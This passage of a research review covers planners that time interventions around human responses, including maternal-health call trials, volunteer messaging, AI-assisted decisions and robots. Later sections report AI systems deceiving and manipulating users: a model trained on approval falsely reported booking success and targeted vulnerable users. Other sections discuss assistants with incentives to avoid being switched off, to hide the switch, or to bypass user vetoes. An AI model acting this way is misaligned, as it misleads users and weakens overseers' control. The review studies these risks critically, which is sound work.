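A call raises either woman's chance of listening next week by 0.3. For A, this increase shrinks to 70% (0.8 − 0.1) of its size with each further week, so the call adds 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1 week of listening in the long run. B would probably have come back without a call, so her increase shrinks to 30% of its size each week and the call adds only 0.3/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.43 weeks.

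The planner can't measure these probabilities for each woman, because most women never receive a call. In *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used records to sort 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups by how their engagement changed without calls, and pooled the few recorded calls within each group. They predicted a new woman's group from registration data such as age, education and income. Later versions used a neural network to predict the four probabilities directly.

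### The 2021 pilot

Mate and colleagues tested the system for seven weeks on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. In one group, the charity called only women who asked for a call. In each of the other two, health workers made about 225 calls a week. They used the model to choose whom to call in one group and followed the order of enrolment in the other.

The trial measured "engagement drops", the fall in the number of engaged women since the week before the trial, added up over the seven weeks. Without calls, there were 1,944 drops. Calls chosen by the model prevented 622 of them, or 32% (p = 0.044), while calling in rotation prevented 101 (p = 0.74). The evidence that the model chose better than rotation (p = 0.098) was weaker than the evidence that the model's calls reduced drops compared with no calls.

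The 622 drops are counted in weeks of listening, not in women kept from dropping out. Spread over 7,668 women and seven weeks, they amount to about 1.2 percentage points of engagement.

The published counts also raise a doubt about the result. The groups started at different levels, so Mate and colleagues measured each group's drops from its own starting point. The last column below is seven times the starting number, minus the drops.

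| Group | Engaged at the start | Drops over seven weeks | Total weeks of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 3,571 | 1,322 | 23,675 |
| Rotation | 3,647 | 1,843 | 23,686 |
| No calls | 3,661 | 1,944 | 23,683 |

The three groups listened almost exactly the same amount. The group with the model's calls had fewer drops because it began with 90 fewer engaged women than the group without calls and then caught up.

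How much of that the calls caused depends on how long a chance difference lasts. If it would have lasted all seven weeks, the published figure of 622 is right. But some women who miss one week's messages start listening again without a call. If 70% of the gap had remained after each week, as for woman A, the model's group would have ended 193 weeks of listening behind without calls. It ended only 8 behind, so the calls would have added about 185 weeks, not 622. The regression that produced the p-values adjusted for registration data, but the paper does not list starting engagement among the adjustments.

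Mate and colleagues also report that 31% of the non-engaged women the model picked in the first week were engaged by week 7, compared with 14% of those called in rotation. But the model was designed to pick women who were likely to become engaged after a call, and some of them might have become engaged anyway.

Two follow-up studies were less encouraging. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (Verma, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's calls did not significantly reduce drops among 44,000 women in January 2022 or 15,000 in May 2022. The May model's predicted probabilities were the most accurate of the three, with an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.33 in the pilot and 0.40 in January, yet the pilot had the best result. The paper concludes that better predictions need not lead to better decisions. That is true in general, but three studies are weak evidence for it, and some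 of the pilot's apparent success may have been luck.

### Training a model on its decisions

In the office example, the less accurate of two models led to better decisions. *Decision-focused learning* trains a model for the quality of its decisions instead of its accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts the network until the recorded behaviour is as likely as possible under its predictions. Decision-focused training works as follows:

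1. The network predicts each woman's four probabilities from her registration data.
2. The planner converts them into Whittle indices, and the indices into a calling policy. The policy has to change smoothly with the indices, so that a small change in the network has a measurable effect.
3. Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how much listening that policy would have produced.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network in the direction that raises this estimate, and the process repeats.

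The network therefore uses its limited capacity for distinctions that affect who gets a call. The third step is the weak point. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* warns that such estimates are often unstable when data are limited, and that the resulting models are hard to interpret.

A trial with 9,000 women compared the two kinds of training. One group of 3,000 received no calls. In each of the other two groups, a model trained in one of the two ways chose 300 women a week to call for six weeks. Verma and colleagues report 1,765 drops in the group without calls. The decision-focused model prevented 560 drops (about 32%) and the accuracy-trained model prevented 181 (10%). This time the researchers checked that the groups had similar engagement at the start, so the objection to the pilot is much weaker here.

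The gain is still modest for the effort. Each model's group received 1,800 calls, so each extra week of one woman listening took about three calls with the better model and ten with the accuracy-trained model.

Standard statistical tests assume that people's outcomes are independent, but here the number of calls is fixed, so whether a woman gets one depends on who else is in her group. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*, developed a method that accounts for this. They also run the model on the group that got no calls, to find the women it would have chosen, and compare them with the women it chose in the group that got calls. Leaving out everyone else removes a lot of noise, and in their tests it usually more than halved the width of the confidence intervals. They re-analysed the 9,000-woman trial with an extended version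 of the method and confirmed the trial's original conclusions.

Using more of each woman's history might help further. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) forecasts from the past eight weeks of engagement rather than the current week alone. In an analysis of 2,252 women over about five months, its method led to 3,736 more messages heard than the Whittle index did, or fewer than two per woman.

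### From listening to health

More listening is useful only if the messages change something. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Beyond Listenership*, a study of 34,453 women randomly assigned to a group that could receive calls or to a control group. Health workers phoned the women the decision-focused model selected, at most once each, between February and April 2024. Between June and October, interviewers surveyed some of the women in the study without knowing which group each was in.

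Listening rose by 3.6% among women who received a call and fell by 8.5% among the women the model would have chosen in the control group. The survey answers differed less. These are the three results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight, from the first two of three enrolment cohorts:

| Survey answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
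| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

The calcium result would mean one more woman taking supplements for every 16 who received a call, which is worthwhile for a short conversation. But the result should be treated with caution. The paper lists results for 22 questions. If the calls had no effect at all, about one of these would fall below p = 0.05 by chance, and the chance of two or more would be around 30% if the questions were independent. The third cohort also showed no significant difference on any question. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that those women already listened more, so extra encouragement had less to add. That may be right, but the explanation was made after the result was known.

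The comparison is also no longer fully random. The intervention group includes only women who answered the health worker's call, about 77% of those chosen, while the control group includes women who might not have answered. The researchers matched women by their Whittle index, but this cannot completely correct for the difference. Everyone in both groups had to answer the survey call, so this difference may be small.

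The birth-weight result is the strongest statistically and the hardest to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a sign that mothers knew more, but 99% of mothers in both groups answered yes to a separate question about whether they knew their baby's weight. The result counts mothers who said their baby weighed at least 2.5 kg, so the groups differ in reported weight. Taken at face value, a single phone call reduced the share of underweight babies from 23% to 16%. That would matter far more than better knowledge, but it is a surprisingly large effect for one call.

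The study also did not measure how much the planner itself contributed to health. It compared calling women the model chose with making no calls, so calls to randomly chosen women might have improved health just as much. Each woman could receive only one call, so the study tested whom to call but not how often, and could not show whether repeated calls would wear people out.

The women who listen more after a call are not always those who need the information most. ARMMAN gives women a risk score from 0 to 3 that has correlated strongly with later health outcomes. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024), many of the women receiving calls had scores of 0 or 1 and already had access to other help. The researchers inferred a new reward from feedback about who should be called. In simulations, a hand-written reward left 388 of 597 high-risk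 women with no chance of a call, while the inferred reward left 7.

### Messages to volunteers

On the website Galaxy Zoo, volunteers classify pictures of galaxies, and most leave after a few. Segal, Gal and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Interventions via Offline Policy Evaluation*, planned when to show them a motivational message. The planner could choose a message saying that their work was helpful, that thousands of others were taking part, or that they needn't worry about mistakes. It could interrupt only once per session, so if it showed a message early, it couldn't show one later.

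The researchers built a Markov decision process from earlier trials with randomly timed messages. Its state includes the user's activity so far and a predicted probability of leaving soon. Because the estimated values were noisy, they checked each planned message against separate data. If users in the same state had classified more galaxies after a different message, or after no message for the rest of the session, the researchers changed the plan.

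The main test ran for about six weeks in 2017 with 3,383 users. Users who received planned messages made 69% more classifications than users under the best earlier rule, which sent a message when someone seemed about to leave. Sending messages at random times did no better than sending none.

The 69% probably overstates the benefit of planning, because the two groups were selected differently. Both include only users who received a message, but the planned group is further limited to users who received at least one of the two messages that the earlier rule never sent. Suppose messages have no effect, half of users make 30 classifications and half make 10, and the planner sends those two messages only to the more active half. The planned group would average 30 and the comparison group 20, an apparent gain of 50%. Comparing everyone assigned to each policy would avoid this problem, but Segal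 and colleagues do not report that comparison.

In a second test, over the next seven weeks, first-time users who received a message made significantly more classifications under the checked plan than under the unchecked one. This comparison is fairer, although the two plans may still have sent messages to different people. Both tests measured engagement. More classifications are useful to astronomers, but the study did not measure whether the volunteers were glad to have stayed.

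### Accuracy now or learning later

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) directly measured one benefit to users, whether they learned anything. Participants chose exercises for fictional people. For each choice, an assistant could offer nothing, an explanation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly varied help, then used the data to learn one policy for accurate decisions and another for later performance without help.

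Two experiments tested these policies, with 316 and 964 people. Each person took part in a single session, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the second experiment. In both experiments, people made more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In some groups, people working with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone. For example, participants in the first experiment who enjoyed demanding thinking were right 75% of the time with the AI, compared with 71% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone.

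That success is weak evidence about planning, because the accuracy policy considered only the current decision. The researchers also gave the policy information no real assistant would have, namely when the AI was wrong, and it mostly withheld help in those cases. With that information, people could in principle have done much better. They would have reached 88% accuracy if they had followed every correct recommendation and been right 59% of the time on the rest.

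The learning policy planned ahead, but people did not learn significantly more with it in either experiment than when they always saw recommendations. In the first experiment, participants who were less inclined to effortful thinking learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment did not reproduce this. There, a fixed rule of showing only explanations helped that group learn more than recommendations did, though it also made them more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second experiment gave people too little practice, and teaching may need longer than a quarter of an hour.

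The same people rarely asked for help. When the assistant offered a help button, they pressed it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. An assistant that helps only when asked would therefore mostly leave them to work alone.

### A robot that estimates compliance

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) tested a POMDP on people. Each participant steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. Participants identified these squares correctly 90% of the time in clear areas and 40% of the time in fog, while the robot was right 75% of the time everywhere. When the participant chose a move, the robot could carry it out, block it or make a different move, with or without an explanation.

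The hidden state was the participant's willingness to comply. The robot started with a broad belief about it, updated that belief whenever the participant accepted or opposed an intervention, and planned ahead by simulating the participant's responses.

In an earlier experiment with 30 people, teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants liked that robot least. They preferred one that blocked a risky move and explained why.

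In the main test, 28 new participants played two rounds with each of three robots, and the researchers analysed the results of 25. Teams scored significantly higher with the POMDP robot than with one that followed a fixed rule, and 68% of participants liked the POMDP robot best. The third robot tried to make them fail. But the fixed rule looked only a few steps ahead, so the improvement could have come from deeper planning rather than from estimating compliance. In simulations, a planner without the model of compliance did worse, but the researchers did not test that version with people.

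The outcome was task success, which is closer to a benefit than engagement is, but two rounds are too few to show whether people would tire of the robot. Natarajan and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps taking control could eventually drive users away. The 2026 memory-task study, with 12 trials per person, was also too short to show whether this happens.

### Newer health trials

Mobile health researchers run months-long trials, but their planners usually optimise something easy to measure. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that the reward is often a short-term change in behaviour, which does not establish a lasting improvement in health. Some trials target behaviours more closely linked to health. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) cites REINFORCE, which personalised messages about taking medication, and PEARL, a four-arm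 randomised trial of an exercise assistant.

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes preparations for a trial of long-term physical activity, using data from heart patients who used the HeartSteps app for about three months. The app randomised whether to send an activity suggestion twice a day, and whether to send a morning message and a planning prompt once a day, each with probability 0.5. The researchers use these records to build simulated patients and to give the planner a reasonable starting model of each new participant. This should reduce the number of bad suggestions in the first weeks, when an annoyed participant might stop using the app before the planner has learned anything about them.

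## When does keeping users engaged work against them?

An assistant cannot help people who have stopped listening, so its designers have good reason to keep users engaged. In the model by Steyvers and Mayer, engagement has value only because engaged users make more correct decisions later. This benefit is slow and expensive to measure, while logs already record listening, clicks and replies, so designers may reward the assistant for engagement itself.

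### Engagement as the reward

Suppose the assistant is rewarded at each step for engagement θ, the user's readiness to follow advice. As calculated earlier, expected engagement at the next step is lower after advice than after silence. Higher engagement now never leads to lower engagement later, so the assistant maximizes its reward by never advising. Users would stay ready to follow advice but never receive any, and they would get 65.1% of decisions right, compared with 86.6% when the assistant is rewarded for correct decisions.

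A real product is more likely to measure engagement by what people do. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 1 each time the user follows its advice. At the default settings, advising on a familiar task then gains θ in immediate reward and loses 0.85θ in later reward. The loss is smaller than the gain at any other settings too, so the assistant maximizes its reward by advising at every step, and users get 83.6% of decisions right. Two reasonable measures of engagement therefore lead to opposite policies, and both policies are worse for the user than the one that results from rewarding correct decisions.

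An assistant rewarded for engagement also benefits from the user's mistakes. In this model, every mistake raises engagement because users see that they need help. If the assistant could also choose the tasks, it would get the most reward by picking ones that the user fails. An assistant rewarded for correct decisions has no such incentive, because each mistake means one fewer correct decision now, and the extra engagement adds at most 0.54 correct decisions later.

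### Mistakes the assistant lets through

Even with the right reward, the assistant may let users make some mistakes so that they will listen later. When users get 90% of familiar tasks right alone, for example, silence on those tasks gave an overall accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 80.6% for constant advice. The equations show where the errors fall in the long run:

| Errors per 1,000 tasks | Constant advice | Silence on familiar tasks |
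|---|---|---|
| On 500 familiar tasks | 38 | 50 |
| On 500 unfamiliar tasks | 153 | 97 |

Silence leads to 12 more errors on familiar tasks and 56 fewer on unfamiliar ones. Silence is therefore better if all errors are equally harmful, as they are in the reward function. If an error on a familiar task did five times as much harm as one on an unfamiliar task, constant advice would be better.

The assistant stays silent here because it can't tell which familiar task the user will get wrong, so it does not knowingly let anyone fail. If it could tell, it should advise the user on that task, because doing so would not harm engagement.

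Users should at least know about this policy, since they bear its consequences and cannot infer it from the assistant's silence. Otherwise they may take silence as approval and stop checking their work. One sentence would be enough, such as "The assistant stays quiet on routine tasks, where you make about one mistake in ten." Telling users need not weaken the policy's effect. In the experiment with financial advice, participants knew that the adviser would sometimes be silent, and the self-rated experts still became more receptive.

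Asking users also helps because only they know how much a missed warning matters to them. But new users can't yet know how tiresome the warnings will be, so the designer should ask again after a few weeks.

### When the plan includes changing the user

A transition function that predicts which actions annoy people can also predict which actions make them dependent. The planner's reward determines whether it uses these predictions to avoid annoying people or to make them dependent.

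Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a Markov decision process in which the assistant's actions can change how the user evaluates things. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one, so showing it gets a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at 100. If the system adds up these rewards, each based on Bob's views at the time, converting him is the best plan whenever it looks three or more steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over time work in roughly this way.

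A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others, because a system with a short horizon doesn't account for the trust it loses through clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

Adding the user's changing state to the model improves its predictions, but Carroll and colleagues point out that it does not settle which version of the person should judge the result. They compare eight possible objectives, including these five:

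| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | The user's earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The assistant holds the user to views they have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | Improvements that only the assistant could bring about don't count |
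| Every possible version of the user, all of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

None of the eight works well in every case. Carroll and colleagues also show that the same numbers can describe a different situation, in which most people would welcome the influence. We therefore cannot tell from a response model alone which influence is acceptable.

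### Training on users' approval

These incentives can matter even when nobody has written down a model of the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings that failed because of a software error, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

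The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In the booking setting, it learned to report success after an error, because users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and behaved well with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity did not change. Inferring a user's character also helps an assistant time its advice, so a designer can't remove the danger just by banning such inferences.

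Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations stopped the false booking reports, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so it can happen without long-range planning.

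Evidence from real users is milder. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. This suggests that users' ratings would not steer a model away from such replies. We cannot tell whether the risky features caused the approval, because we don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply.

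People also choose agreeable assistants when they can compare them. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

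Some companies optimise for engagement openly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers selected training examples partly by predicting whether a user would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Seven of the eight models released after launch raised engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

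The eighth model got an unusually high score from the model Meta used to predict users' preferences, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. The developers now treat very high scores as a warning. This helps them avoid misjudging what keeps people talking, but it would not protect users from a system that accurately predicts what will keep them talking. The developers also checked safety and how well the characters followed instructions, but a week of engagement data does not measure whether people were better off.

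*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a long-term study, found that people who used AI companions more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being later. The estimated associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03) and may have arisen because people whose lives were getting worse turned to their companions more.

### The off switch

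A planner that accounts for being switched off, like the one Mayer describes, has an incentive to prevent it. In the earlier switch-off model, where each intervention had a 10% chance of making the user switch the assistant off for good, halving that chance would raise the planner's expected value by 39%. The gain would be the same whether the assistant became less annoying or someone hid the switch in a menu.

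In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a machine would leave its off switch working. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose an assistant wants to move a meeting, and the move has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to the user and a 30% chance of being worth −1. Moving it at once has an expected value of 0.4. If the user knows whether the move is good and stops it when it is bad, proposing it has an expected value of 0.7, so the assistant should let the user decide.

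Now suppose the assistant models users as blocking 20% of proposals at random. Proposing the move is then worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the assistant should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that this happens when the designer treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment, whose choices don't depend on how good the action is.

A planner can avoid this mistake even when the user is part of the transition function. If the response model makes the chance of a veto depend on the action's hidden value to the user, a veto is evidence about that value. But a model that predicts switch-offs only from the number of recent pop-ups leaves that value out. The planner can use it to avoid switch-offs, but not to infer whether the user had good reason for them.

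*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly argues that capable AI agents in general have an incentive to make human vetoes less likely, unless they treat a veto as useful information or as a correction of their own errors. It concludes that lawmakers can't assume that requiring human oversight will reduce risk.

People also make mistakes, which weakens the reason to defer. If the user in the meeting example makes the wrong choice with probability e, proposing the move is worth 0.7 − e, so the assistant should defer only if e is below 0.3. If the assistant is 95% sure the move is good, that threshold falls to 0.05. In Mayer's experiment, people were slow to turn useful advice back on. A confident assistant could treat this delay as an error and conclude that it should override them.

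Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the assistant creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what it really knows. Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

Private information complicates the matter further. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

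| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user should approve only on version 2, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The best plan therefore includes bypassing the user, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

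If the assistant could tell the user which code it has, the user would approve only the two good combinations. The average would rise to 2, which is better than the assistant could do by acting alone. But Garber and colleagues show that both partial communication and giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less.

These games last one round, and asking carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to many steps, and *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for each question and each review. With these penalties, both sides are worse off if the assistant asks a question whose answer would not change the decision, so it again has to decide when to interrupt.

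### What designers can do

Calculating the planner's future reward as if the assistant were always on removes the incentive to avoid being switched off. In the switch-off model, however, this also lowers the threshold for speaking to zero, so the assistant interrupts at every opportunity and loses the 14% gain from careful timing. It seems better to keep the incentive but restrict how the planner can act on it, by letting it choose when the assistant speaks but not where the switch is or what happens when someone uses it. This is easy in a reminder app with fixed messages. A language model that writes its own messages could also produce ones that discourage the user from switching it off, so its designers would have to restrict and check what it writes as well.

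The reward should be as close as possible to a measured benefit. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models optimised for well-being, suggests measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. Regret is not enough, because users can't regret harm they haven't noticed. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations in which users had acted on the AI's words, often with regret, had far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs had more than average, probably because those users hadn't noticed. Designers therefore also need measures that don't depend on the user's opinion, such as the accuracy of decisions or a comparison with randomly chosen people who don't have the assistant.

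A limit on influence is harder to set. A complete ban would require the user's state to develop just as it would have without the assistant. If that state includes engagement, the assistant in Steyvers and Mayer's model could never advise, and accuracy would again be 65.1%. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead proposes limiting the change relative to a baseline policy. If advice could lower expected engagement by at most 0.1 compared with silence, the assistant could always advise on unfamiliar tasks, where the reduction is at most 0.09. It could advise on familiar tasks only if engagement were already below about a third. This is close to the best policy, but only because the limit of 0.1 suits these settings.

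Kanwal and Tran also argue that no interactive system is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier than others. Carroll and colleagues note that in teaching and therapy, influence may be the main benefit. These are good arguments against banning all influence, but weak ones for rewarding engagement. A tutor changes what students can do, and often what they enjoy, without needing to be rewarded for the hours students spend in lessons.

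Users can also set some limits, such as the maximum number of interruptions a day or the kinds of task on which they want silence. *Position* proposes that users choose the assistant's role, and that the assistant may disagree with them if it gives reasons and accepts being overruled. Some people will choose badly, like the participants who took too much advice on easy trials. An assistant could help by reporting once a month how often it stayed silent and how many mistakes the user made on those tasks, then asking whether to change the setting.
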